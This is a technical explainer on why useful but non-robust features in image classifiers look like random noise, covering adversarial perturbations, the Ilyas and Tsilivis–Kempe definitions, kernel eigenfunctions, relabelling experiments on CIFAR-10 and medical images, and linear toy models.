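# Why useful non-robust features look like random patterns, and what pictures of kernel eigenfunctions show

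## The puzzle and the terms needed to state it

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "car" or "aeroplane". Most classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training runs the network on many labelled pictures and adjusts the weights a little each time to bring the outputs closer to the labels. These adjustments depend only on how well the outputs match the labels, and a person would not recognise some of the patterns that produce the right answer.

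*Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), a set of lecture notes from a course by the computer scientist Julia Kempe, includes a figure of functions that separate cars from aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. The caption describes the functions as very accurate, but when drawn as images they "appear as random patterns to a human eye", with no recognisable wheel or wing. They are also fragile, because a change to the photograph too small to notice can reverse the classification. The pictures come from *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022), which used theory about very wide networks to split a classifier's prediction into parts and draw each part separately.

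### Small changes that reverse a prediction

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a model give the wrong label. Random noise of similar size does little harm. To find a perturbation, an attacker works out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the model's error, then changes all the values accordingly at once. The simplest method does this in a single step. A stronger method, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps and brings the image back whenever a step takes it outside the permitted range.

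The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, a convention that *Auto-ART* (2026) traces to work by Madry and colleagues. A digital photograph stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255, so the attacker may shift each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 such values, and the attacker can change all of them at once. Cagnetta and colleagues note that 40 steps of 2/255, kept within this limit, are enough to break an ordinary network's predictions completely. Other limits are also in use, and 4/255 is common for larger photographs, so a claim of robustness means little unless the limit is given.

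A "small" change can also be visible. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a study in which people looked at 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled a leading network. The researchers judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had hidden the labelled object or added signs of a different one. The share is presumably lower among all attacked images, since this sample included only those that had fooled a strong model. Still, some of the errors counted against the network at this limit involve images that no longer match their labels.

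At each step, adversarial training perturbs the current images to make the error as large as the limit allows, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on those perturbed images. The resulting networks resist attack much better but do somewhat worse on ordinary pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under a limit of 8/255 labelled 93.6% of untouched test images and 75.28% of attacked ones correctly. The best ordinary model labelled 99.5% of the untouched images correctly.

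### Features, usefulness and robustness

One explanation for that lost accuracy is that adversarial training stops the network from using patterns that were helping it. To make this idea precise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) define a feature as any function from an image to a number. A score for how furry the picture looks, the brightness of the top left pixel, and the output of a whole network are all features.

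Take two classes and write the label $y$ as +1 or −1. Ilyas and colleagues rescale each feature $f$ so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. They call it useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,]\;\ge\;\rho,\qquad \rho>0$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over images $x$ and their labels. A useful feature is robust if some correlation survives the worst permitted change $\delta$ to each image:

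$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\;\ge\;\gamma,\qquad \gamma>0$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, and "inf" gives the value under the most damaging one. A useful non-robust feature passes the first test by a clear margin because it predicts the label on ordinary images, but it fails the second because the attacker can reverse its correlation with the label.

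Tsilivis and Kempe keep the idea but count right answers. They treat the sign of the feature as its guess, and define usefulness and robustness as the two accuracies

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}\,\big[\mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{sign} f(x)=y\}\big],\qquad \gamma=\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{B}}\mathbb{1}\{\operatorname{sign} f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mathcal{B}$ is again the set of permitted changes. A feature is useful if $\rho$ beats always guessing the commonest class, which means 50% for equal numbers of cars and aeroplanes. It is useful but non-robust if $\gamma$ is zero or very close to it. With more than two classes the feature returns one score per class and the highest score is its guess. Tsilivis and Kempe give this easy extension as their reason for switching to accuracy.

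The two definitions of usefulness can give different results for the same feature. Suppose that in each class, a feature's score has the correct sign and magnitude 1/3 for 90% of images, and the wrong sign and magnitude 3 for the other 10%. Its accuracy is 90%, but its correlation with the label is 0.9 × 1/3 − 0.1 × 3 = 0. So the feature is highly useful by accuracy but not by correlation, because only correlation depends on the size of the scores.

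The two definitions differ more on robustness. If a feature always outputs +1 or −1 and the classes are balanced, its correlation is twice its accuracy minus one. If an attack lowers its accuracy to 30%, the correlation falls to −0.4, so Ilyas and colleagues would class the feature as non-robust. Tsilivis and Kempe would class it as robust, since they accept any accuracy clearly above zero. A "robust" feature in their plots may therefore do worse than chance under attack, and the two papers' counts of robust features can't be compared directly. The features Tsilivis and Kempe class as non-robust are the extreme cases, where an attacker can make nearly every answer wrong.

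The attacker's target also matters. Both sets of formulas let the attacker target the feature itself. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, instead describe the perturbation as the one that most increases the whole network's error, and then examine how it affects the feature. A feature could remain useful under that perturbation but not under an attack designed for it.

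The correlation definition has another weakness. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that blending a robust useful feature with a fragile useless one produces a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though its fragile part predicts nothing. Measuring accuracy instead of correlation does not obviously fix this, since an attacker can still reverse the blend's prediction through its fragile part. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point but replied that their experiments rule out such blends even though their definition does not. Goh agreed about the experiments.

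### Kernels and the neural tangent kernel in words

The definitions do not help anyone find a useful non-robust feature inside a network. Tsilivis and Kempe found such features with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. A kernel machine classifies a new picture by scoring its similarity to every training picture and adding up the scores, each multiplied by a number fixed during training.

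The similarities among the training pictures themselves form a square table, the Gram matrix. With two cars and an aeroplane, and invented scores, it might look like this:

| | Car A | Car B | Aeroplane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car A | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Car B | 0.7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Aeroplane | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |

An eigenvector of this table is a list of three numbers, one per picture, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. One example is (1, 1, −4). Multiplying the first row by it gives 1 × 1 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0.9. The second row also gives 0.9 and the third gives −3.6, so the result is the original list times 0.9, and 0.9 is the eigenvalue. The table has two more eigenvectors: (2, 2, 1), with eigenvalue 1.8, and (1, −1, 0), with eigenvalue 0.3.

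The list with the largest eigenvalue gives all three pictures the same sign, so it reflects what they have in common. The list (1, 1, −4) gives the cars one sign and the aeroplane the other, which is the contrast a classifier needs. The last list separates car A from car B, which doesn't help when both cars have the same label.

An eigenvector has values only for the training pictures, but the kernel extends it to any picture. The extended version is called an eigenfunction. The machine's prediction is a sum of parts, one per eigenvector. Each part, called a kernel feature, maps pictures to numbers, so it fits the definitions above and can be tested separately for usefulness and robustness. The car and aeroplane task has 10,000 training pictures, so it has 10,000 eigenvectors. The figure in the lecture notes labels each drawing with an index, which is the eigenvector's rank by eigenvalue,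 from 1 (largest) to 10,000 (smallest).

The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, connects this to neural networks. Under this kernel, two pictures are similar if the same small changes to the weights would change the network's output on both. The kernel is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights for the two pictures, where each gradient lists how strongly each weight affects the output. In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training, and the version computed from an actual network at a given moment is called the empirical NTK. In an infinitely wide network, suitably set up and trained in very small steps, the kernel stays fixed. It is determined by the architecture before training starts, and the trained network is equivalent to a kernel machine that uses it. The pictures in the lecture notes are for this infinite-width case, and no network in practical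 use is infinitely wide.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

The main evidence that useful non-robust features exist in real image data is that networks trained on pictures whose labels match only the adversarial perturbations still do well on normal test pictures. In one such experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, a network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. Mouton and colleagues repeated that experiment on five sets of medical images and beat chance on all of them. Even if such features exist, they do not explain every adversarial example. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool a classifier but carry nothing a new network can learn from, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates such "adversarial bugs" from attacks that work through useful features. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019),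 in *Discussion and Author Responses*, wrote that they had never meant to rule bugs out. How widely the features are useful is also in dispute. *Natural Jammers* (2026) cites work from 2023 arguing that they help only in supervised training (training on labelled examples).

Even if useful non-robust features exist, their random look could come from the features themselves or from the method used to draw them. A feature is a function of 3,072 numbers, so it has no appearance of its own. Tsilivis and Kempe drew gradient pictures, which show how much changing each pixel would change a feature's output for one chosen photograph. If the feature is a weighted sum of pixels, the picture is the same for every photograph and captures the feature completely. For any other feature, the picture can change with the photograph, so a noisy picture might reflect the feature, the photograph or the drawing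 method.

Several authors attribute the random look of these features to their fragility. Ilyas and colleagues call the features "brittle and (thus) incomprehensible to humans", and Mouton and colleagues describe the noise-like appearance as a side-effect of brittleness. But the definitions do not imply that a brittle feature is incomprehensible. Suppose the aeroplane pictures in a dataset are on average 4 levels brighter than the car pictures, with little variation within each class. Overall brightness would then be a useful feature, and an attacker allowed 8 levels per pixel could reverse it. Its gradient picture would be a uniform square, and what it measures would be easy to explain. If real non-robust features look like noise, something besides their fragility must explain it. The evidence on their appearance is also thin. So far, "random" is only how researchers have described their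 own pictures, and *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) lists only two earlier works that drew kernel eigenvectors for image models.

The remaining question is whether people's ability to read a feature reveals anything about its role in the model. The word "feature" is ambiguous here. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) points out that researchers who take trained networks apart to see how they work tend to use it for components that match concepts people understand, while theorists define features through the NTK, with no reference to people. An unreadable feature is nearly a contradiction in the first usage but ordinary in the second. In the theorists' sense, a model could rely heavily on a feature nobody can read while barely using one that makes a clear picture.

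Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as models rely on non-robust features, no explanation of a model can be both meaningful to people and faithful to what the model does. They also argue that methods that make explanations easier for people to read hide part of what the model uses. Their conclusion holds only if the features are unreadable in themselves, not just in gradient pictures. It also requires ordinary trained networks to depend on these features in practice, which is a stronger condition than the features being available to learn.

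## Experiments that train networks on altered images

Features can't be cut directly out of a photograph, so Ilyas and colleagues used trained networks to alter the images. A new network trained on the altered images can only benefit from patterns that still match the labels. Its accuracy on ordinary test photographs then measures how useful those patterns are.

### Images rebuilt to match a network's internal values

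One of their datasets, the "robustified" images, tests whether ordinary training produces a robust network once the non-robust features no longer help. The construction begins with an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image network. Just before its final layer, this network turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $g(x)$, from which it computes the class scores. Ilyas and colleagues treat these numbers as the features the network uses. For each training image $x$ they pick another training image at random and adjust its pixels over 1,000 steps until its list matches that of $x$:

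$$\min_{x_r}\;\lVert g(x_r)-g(x)\rVert_2$$

The result $x_r$ gets the label of $x$. A new network then trains on these images in the ordinary way, without attacks.

The random starting image is meant to make all other features useless. It may contain patterns that the robust network ignores, but they have no systematic relation to the new label. This works only if the adjustment does not change those patterns, which Ilyas and colleagues assume. As a control, they built a second set in the same way from an ordinary network's list of numbers.

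They measure the size of an attack differently from the 8/255 convention. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, they square all the changes, add them up and take the square root, and the result may not exceed a limit such as 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, a limit of 0.5 allows a shift of about 2.3 levels out of 255 in each. The accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test set were:

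| Training | No attack | Limit 0.25 | Limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing the images alone raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.49% to 48.20%, so fragility depends on the data as well as the training method. The new network is still far less robust than the adversarially trained one, and the gap widens under larger attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* repeated the experiment with the usual limit of 8/255, which permits a total change about seven times as large as 0.25. Accuracy under attack was then 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training.

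They also found a likely reason. They used the internal values of the network trained on robustified images to build another generation of images. These looked like the control images, with little visible trace of the labelled class. The network had apparently learned fragile features again from images that were meant to contain only robust ones.

### Perturbed images with the wrong labels

The robustified images show what happens when non-robust features stop being useful. Ilyas and colleagues built two more sets of images to test whether those features are enough by themselves. In these sets, only the perturbations were meant to indicate the correct label.

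They first trained an ordinary network on the original images; call it the source network. For each training image they chose a target class $t$ and used projected gradient descent, with 100 steps and a limit of 0.5, to find the nearby image that the source network most strongly assigns to that class:

$$x_{adv}=\underset{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}{\arg\min}\;L(x',t)$$

Here $L$ is the source network's error when $t is treated as the correct answer. They then relabelled the perturbed image as $t$. To a person, the whole training set looks mislabelled. For example, a photograph that still looks like a cat might have the label "ship".

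In the random-target set, Ilyas and colleagues drew the target class $t$ at random for each image. In the fixed-shift set, $t$ was always the next class in CIFAR-10's list, so every cat was labelled "deer" and every deer "dog". They trained a new network from scratch on each set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as "dog" and "bird".

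| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet baseline is different because 118 of the 203 original categories grouped into the nine classes are dogs. If each category has the same number of test images, always answering "dog" would score 58%. Training on either altered set wouldn't teach a network to do that, though, because random targets make all labels about equally common and the fixed shift gives dog images a different label.

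The CIFAR-10 results also hold on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images, so they are not specific to the original, much-used test set. On the newer images, networks trained on random targets scored 55%, and those trained with the fixed shift scored 44%.

### Why the fixed shift is the stricter test

A network trained on the random-target set may classify ordinary photographs correctly by using a robust feature, so its accuracy does not prove that it learned non-robust ones. Suppose a robust feature equals +1 for every cat and −1 for every dog, and the attacker can move it by only 0.1. Because the labels are assigned at random, the feature is unrelated to them at first. The attack then raises it slightly in images labelled "cat" and lowers it slightly in those labelled "dog", so its average becomes +0.1 for one label and −0.1 for the other. A new network can learn this weak but correct relation.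 It would then correctly classify every ordinary photograph, where the feature is +1 or −1.

If the labels of all cats and dogs are swapped instead, the cats, now labelled "dog", start at +1 and the attack can lower them only to +0.9. A network that uses the feature learns that high values mean "dog" and gets every ordinary photograph wrong. Robust features in the fixed-shift set therefore lower the test score, and non-robust features have to outweigh them.

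Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this leakage with ten features from a robust linear model, each a weighted sum of pixels. A classifier restricted to these features scored 23.5% on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs after training on the random-target set. Goh compared this with a total of 88%, but that is the Restricted ImageNet score. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so the leak could account for a larger part of the result than this comparison suggests. After training on the fixed-shift set, the same kind of classifier scored 6.81%, below chance. More complicated robust features might leak more, but under the fixed shift, a leak would help only if it reversed a feature's sign.

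Ilyas and colleagues also measured how often the new network relied on the visible objects. On ordinary test photographs, the network trained on the fixed-shift set gave the true class 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2%. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the new network gave the true class 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5%. Perturbations that fool a robust network within the same limit evidently contain little that a new network can use, so the new network learned to match the visible objects to their shifted labels.

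### What the accuracies reveal about appearance

The fixed-shift result supports the conclusion that changes people do not notice can carry enough information about the label for a network to classify new, ordinary photographs. Those photographs must also contain this information, since the test images are unaltered.

The result says much less about what the patterns look like. A perturbation changes everything the source network responds to at once, and the experiment returns a single accuracy for the mixture. It never isolates one feature, and it gives nobody a picture of one. (Goh did exhibit individual useful non-robust features, but in linear models.)

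People might also overlook a recognisable shape because it is faint. An outline of a wing, drawn two levels brighter than its surroundings, would be as hard to notice as noise of the same strength. So the fact that the altered photographs look unchanged is no evidence that the changes are random.

A variant of the image-rebuilding experiment comes closer to showing what the features look like. Ilyas and colleagues started from random noise instead of a photograph and adjusted it for 10,000 steps to match a network's internal values. The images matched to the robust network resembled the originals, while those matched to the ordinary network were unrecognisable. But each image reflects all of a network's features together, and networks trained on the unrecognisable images scored only 45.6%, perhaps because those images are so unlike photographs.

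### Perturbations that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran built a set of adversarial perturbations that fool a network but teach a new network nothing, which suggests that not every perturbation works by altering useful features. Like projected gradient descent, the attack takes steps that make the attacked network more confident in the wrong class. Each step also has to keep ten other networks, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, confident in the true class. The perturbation therefore avoids whatever the ten share with the attacked network and exploits what is peculiar to the attacked network.

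With a limit of 8/255, these perturbations fooled the attacked network 98.6% of the time but a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Ordinary perturbations fooled the two networks 99.6% and 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-shift experiment with both kinds:

| Perturbations in the fixed-shift set | Test images given the true label | Test images given the shifted label |
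|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Made to avoid the other networks | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The network learned nothing about the true labels from the new perturbations, and instead learned to give the visible objects the wrong labels. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that these "bugs" also fail to transfer to other networks. They had already found that the architectures that learned most from the fixed-shift set were also the most easily fooled by perturbations made for the source network. Nakkiran's set fits the same trend. Both observations make sense if perturbations transfer between networks by altering features that the networks share.

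Ilyas and colleagues stressed that, with ordinary perturbations, their new network followed the non-robust features more often than the visible objects. In Nakkiran's version, the network followed the visible objects more often. With the other way of measuring perturbation size and a limit of 2.5, it followed the non-robust features more often, giving 33.2% true labels and 27.3% shifted ones. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* reports 33.4% true labels in another replication. All of these scores are well above guessing, so they still support the existence of useful non-robust features. Which kind of feature the network follows more often when the two conflict seems to depend on the details of the attack and the training.

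Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when nothing in the data requires it to be. Each image was almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the images were mislabelled. A simple rule based on overall brightness withstands very large changes to these images. Nakkiran trained a network until it had memorised nearly all of 10,000 such images. Changing each pixel by 0.01, a tenth of the maximum noise, then changed the network's answer on almost every test image. The same network was robust after one pass through the training data. It became fragile because further training bent the boundary between the classes around the mislabelled examples.

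### How often ordinary attacks exploit one network's blind spots

Nakkiran had to search for bugs on purpose, which leaves open how common they are in ordinary attacks. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* offers a measurement. Alongside the attacked network, the researchers trained four more with the same architecture and training procedure but different random starting weights. They then compared the four networks' average output before and after the attack:

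$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x),\,\tilde f(x_{adv})\big)}{d_{y,t}}$$

Here $\tilde f$ is the average output, and $JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The divisor $d_{y,t}$ is the typical distance between two ordinary images, one from the true class and one from the target class. A score near 1 means the perturbation changes the four networks' output about as much as replacing the image with a real one from the target class would. A score near 0 means the perturbation fools the attacked network but hardly affects the rest.

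The table gives the share of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10, which makes them likely bugs:

| Limit per pixel value | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | 3.5% |

The smallest attacks on an ordinary network mostly exploit bugs specific to that network, while attacks at the usual limit almost always change something the other networks also respond to. Nakkiran's perturbations also had a limit of 8/255, so attacks of that size can still exploit such bugs, but ordinary ones rarely do.

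Two further tests suggest that the score reflects a real difference. In the first, perturbed images underwent random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Ordinary perturbations still produced the target class 95.1% of the time, but perturbations built by Nakkiran's method did so only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of the images perturbed this way returned to their true class. The second test repeated the retraining experiments with Nakkiran-style perturbations. Accuracy was 11.3% for the random-target set and 7.8% for the fixed-shift set, which is no better than guessing.

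Changing the training method can also reduce bugs without making the shared features more robust. Sharpness-aware minimisation trains a network so that small changes to its weights do little harm. It cut the share of likely bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%, but the perturbation needed to alter the shared features stayed at about 0.013 per pixel value, compared with 0.051 for an adversarially trained network. Both measures should have changed together if bugs and non-robust features were the same thing.

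The score treats anything the five networks share as a feature of the data, which may be wrong. All five have the same architecture and training procedure, so they could share a weakness that has nothing to do with the photographs. The retraining experiments guard against this error better, because a shared weakness unrelated to the labels should not help a network classify ordinary test images.

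These results are a reason not to treat a picture of a perturbation as a picture of a non-robust feature. When the limit on the perturbation's size is small, much of the picture may come from the peculiarities of a single network.

### Whether the labels or the geometry explain the result

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations are not needed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, kept the 18,768 training images it misclassified, and labelled them with its incorrect predictions. A new network trained only on these unperturbed, mislabelled images scored 49.7% on the ordinary test set.

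In an even stranger version, a network trained on handwritten digits labeled pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled an "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels scored 91.04% on real digits. According to Wallace, the labels contain information about the first network, and the new network partly reconstructs it. Researchers call this kind of copying distillation.

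Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had always understood the process as copying a network's features, and that the copy can classify new photographs only if those features are useful. They gave the example of a half-trained network that calls a horse on grass a "frog" because it associates green with frogs. A new network trained on that error learns something true about frogs. They also noted that the labels on Nakkiran's perturbed images match the attacked network's answers just as well, yet a new network trained on those images learns nothing that helps it classify new photographs.

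The fixed-shift set provides another answer to Wallace because its labels depend only on each image's true class. The labels would be the same for any source network, so any information about that network must have entered through the perturbations. Wallace's experiments do show that people can't reliably judge what a network can learn from a training set by looking at it, since few would expect a network to learn to recognize digits from images of dresses.

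*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) gives a geometric explanation instead. It treats natural images as lying on a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. The source network's boundary between, say, cats and guacamole runs close to this sheet, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole. An attack pushes each cat image down through the boundary and each guacamole image up through it. A new network trained on the pushed images must separate the raised guacamole images, now labeled "cat", from the lowered cat images, now labeled "guacamole". Its boundary ends up in nearly the same place as the old one, so the original cat images are on the correct side again.

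This explanation doesn't refute the claim that useful non-robust features exist, because the new network's whole output also counts as a feature. But it does affect what a picture of such a feature might show. If attacks push images off the sheet, the images move in directions in which photographs hardly vary, and there is little reason to expect a picture of such a direction to resemble an object.

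### Usefulness under other ways of learning

All the experiments described so far use supervised training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether non-robust features help in other kinds of training. They compared the features to a backdoor, a meaningless mark added to the training images of one class. A network can learn to predict the class from the mark, but the mark contains nothing about what the class looks like. In their view, a truly useful feature should help in several kinds of training.

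They rebuilt the robustified and control sets of Ilyas and colleagues and trained networks on them in four ways. One was supervised, and the other three used no labels: contrastive learning, which matches altered versions of the same image; masked image modelling, which fills in hidden patches; and diffusion, which removes added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on the same set, with its labels, to predict the class from each network's internal values.

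Li and colleagues report each score as a share of what the same method achieves with original images. On CIFAR-10, the control images, which should offer only non-robust features, gave 91% under supervised training but 51% with diffusion, 43% with contrastive learning and 31% with masked modelling. The robustified images gave between 79% and 90% under all four methods. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes, the control images gave 65% under supervised training and between 7% and 14% under the other methods.

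The low scores may mean that these methods discard faint patterns, which is a less dramatic explanation than the title suggests. In the control set, nearly everything visible comes from a randomly chosen starting image, and only a faint alteration matches the label. Representing this alteration barely helps a network learn to fill in missing patches, because the alteration hardly affects the pixels. The scores therefore don't show that the patterns carry no information about the label.

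In the reverse experiment, Li and colleagues built similar sets from the fragile features of networks that had learned without labels. With features from a contrastive network, contrastive learning reached 60.02% on CIFAR-10, but supervised training only 18.71%. This result is harder to explain away, because supervised training had labels to guide it to the patterns and still made little use of them. Different ways of learning seem to produce different fragile features.

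In the same paper, attacks also transferred well between three architectures trained with labels but poorly between different ways of learning. Perturbations that maximised the contrastive error lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%, whereas a direct attack lowered it to 0.78%. Part of this gap came from extra components in the contrastive set-up, since removing them let the contrastive attack lower accuracy to 59.76%.

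These results are consistent with the original claim that the features predict labels on ordinary images. But they weaken the case for describing the features as properties of the photographs alone, because a feature that supervised networks learn easily may be of little use to a network trained for a different objective.

Li and colleagues also show non-robust examples that began as random noise, and describe them as noise-like and meaningless to people. Their listed settings for CIFAR-10 let the procedure move a non-robust image by at most 0.5 from its starting point but set no limit for robust images. If the pictured examples were made with these settings, the non-robust ones would have looked like noise whatever the features were.

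### Medical images and misleading cues

Most of this evidence comes from small photographs of animals and vehicles. Mouton and colleagues used random targets for their five medical datasets, which include tissue slides, chest X-rays and CT scans. They reduced the images to 32 by 32 pixels and perturbed only those that the source network classified correctly, by at most 4/255. They report balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy over the classes so that a common diagnosis cannot dominate the score. Networks trained only on the relabelled images reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on detecting pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

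Goh's loophole applies here, because Mouton and colleagues did not build a fixed-shift set. It may not apply to the pneumonia task, which has only two classes. If every image in that task got a wrong target, the relabelling was a fixed swap, and the network scored 81.62% even though everything visible pointed to the wrong diagnosis.

The study also estimates how much ordinary networks gain from non-robust features. Adversarial training, which discourages their use, lowered accuracy from 88.55% to 76.08% on tissue slides and from 82.90% to 72.60% on retinal scans. But when the researchers blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast, the adversarially trained network did better, averaging 45.78% against the ordinary network's 24.89% on tissue slides, and 60.90% against 27.72% on retinal scans. Pneumonia detection was the exception, so a network that is vulnerable to attack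 is not always vulnerable to everyday image damage. Adversarial training changes more than the choice of features, however, so these differences only roughly measure what the features contribute.

A feature that helps on average can mislead on particular images, even unaltered ones. *Natural Jammers* compares ordinary and adversarially trained networks on the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet. In one pair, the ordinary network alone was right on 10.00% of the images, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.28%. The researchers attribute the ordinary network's errors on that 4.28% to non-robust cues that point to the wrong class. When they removed fine detail from these images, the ordinary network got 31.8% of them right.

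That recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had selected images on which the ordinary network scored zero, so almost any change to its answers could only raise the score. Some of the images may also be borderline cases. That would be consistent with the study's finding that trimming 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, while others replaced them and kept the total nearly the same.

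A transplant experiment in the same study gives more direct evidence about what a non-robust pattern is. The researchers took the fine detail from a photograph that misled the ordinary network and combined it with the coarse content of a photograph that both networks classified correctly. The combined image received the first photograph's wrong label only 0.17% of the time. When they put the fine detail back with its own coarse content, the wrong label returned in 99.9% of cases. The photographs that supplied the new coarse content were easy to classify, which makes a low transfer rate more likely. Still, the effect of the fine detail depended on the rest of the photograph, so a drawing of the detail alone would leave out part of what the network was responding to.

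## Linear models and how an accurate pattern can look random

A linear classifier guesses the class from the sign of a weighted sum of the pixel values. A picture of the weights shows the whole classifier, so any noise in the picture is part of the feature itself. Short calculations also give the feature's accuracy and fragility.

### One strong clue and thousands of weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, invented a small artificial dataset in which accuracy and robustness conflict. Cagnetta and colleagues give a version with specific numbers. Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ values. The strong value $x_0$ equals $y$ 90% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ values are weak clues, mostly noise:

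$$x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{10\,y}{\sqrt d},\,1\right)$$

Each weak value independently follows a bell curve with variance 1, centred slightly above zero for one class and slightly below zero for the other.

With $d=3{,}072$, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the centres are at ±0.18, and the sign of a single weak value matches the label about 57% of the time. Averaging all the weak values keeps the centres at ±0.18 but shrinks the standard deviation from 1 to about 0.018. Each centre is then ten standard deviations from zero, so the average has the wrong sign less than once in $10^{23}$ examples.

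If an attacker shifts every value by $20/\sqrt d$, or 0.36, against the label, the centre moves from 0.18 to −0.18, so the average almost always gives the wrong label. The strong value is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.36 can't change its sign.

The same conflict arises however a classifier combines these values. If a classifier is right on 99% of ordinary examples, it is wrong on at most a tenth of the 10% in which the strong value is wrong. So when the strong value and the weak ones disagree, it must follow the weak ones at least nine times in ten. The attack makes the weak values point to the wrong class in every example, which creates the same disagreement in the 90% of examples where the strong value is right. The classifier follows the weak values there too, so its accuracy under attack is at most 9%.

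Tsipras and colleagues prove in general that if the strong value is right with probability $p$ and a classifier's ordinary error rate is $e$, the classifier's accuracy under attack is at most $e\,p/(1-p)$. More training data doesn't help, because the limit comes from the data distribution. They also prove that adversarial training gives a linear classifier with accuracy $p$ both with and without an attack, the same accuracy as using the strong value alone.

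Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in linear classifiers trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to features that correlated weakly with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave none to features whose correlation fell below a threshold. A classifier restricted to the better-correlated features was robust without adversarial training. Adding the weaker features raised its accuracy but lowered its robustness. They caution that with limited data, some brittle weights could come from noise in the training set.

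### The same accuracy with a different picture

In the lecture notes' version, the label shifts every weak value in the same direction, so the averaging classifier has equal weights and its picture is a plain grey square. The picture looks random if we instead fix a sign $s_i$ for each position $i$ with a single coin toss and move the centre of that weak value to $10\,s_i\,y/\sqrt d$. The right weights are now $s_i/d$. Multiplying each value by its own $s_i$ turns the new problem back into the old one, so the classifier is exactly as accurate and fragile as before. But its picture is now 3,072 randomly ordered pluses and minuses, which look like coloured static when shown as a colour image.

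The signs could instead trace the outline of a wing. That classifier would be just as accurate and just as fragile, but people could recognize the shape in its picture. In this model, the classifier is fragile because its evidence is spread thinly over many values, while its appearance depends on how the signs are arranged. Nearly all of the $2^{3072}$ possible arrangements look like static, because very few contain a shape.

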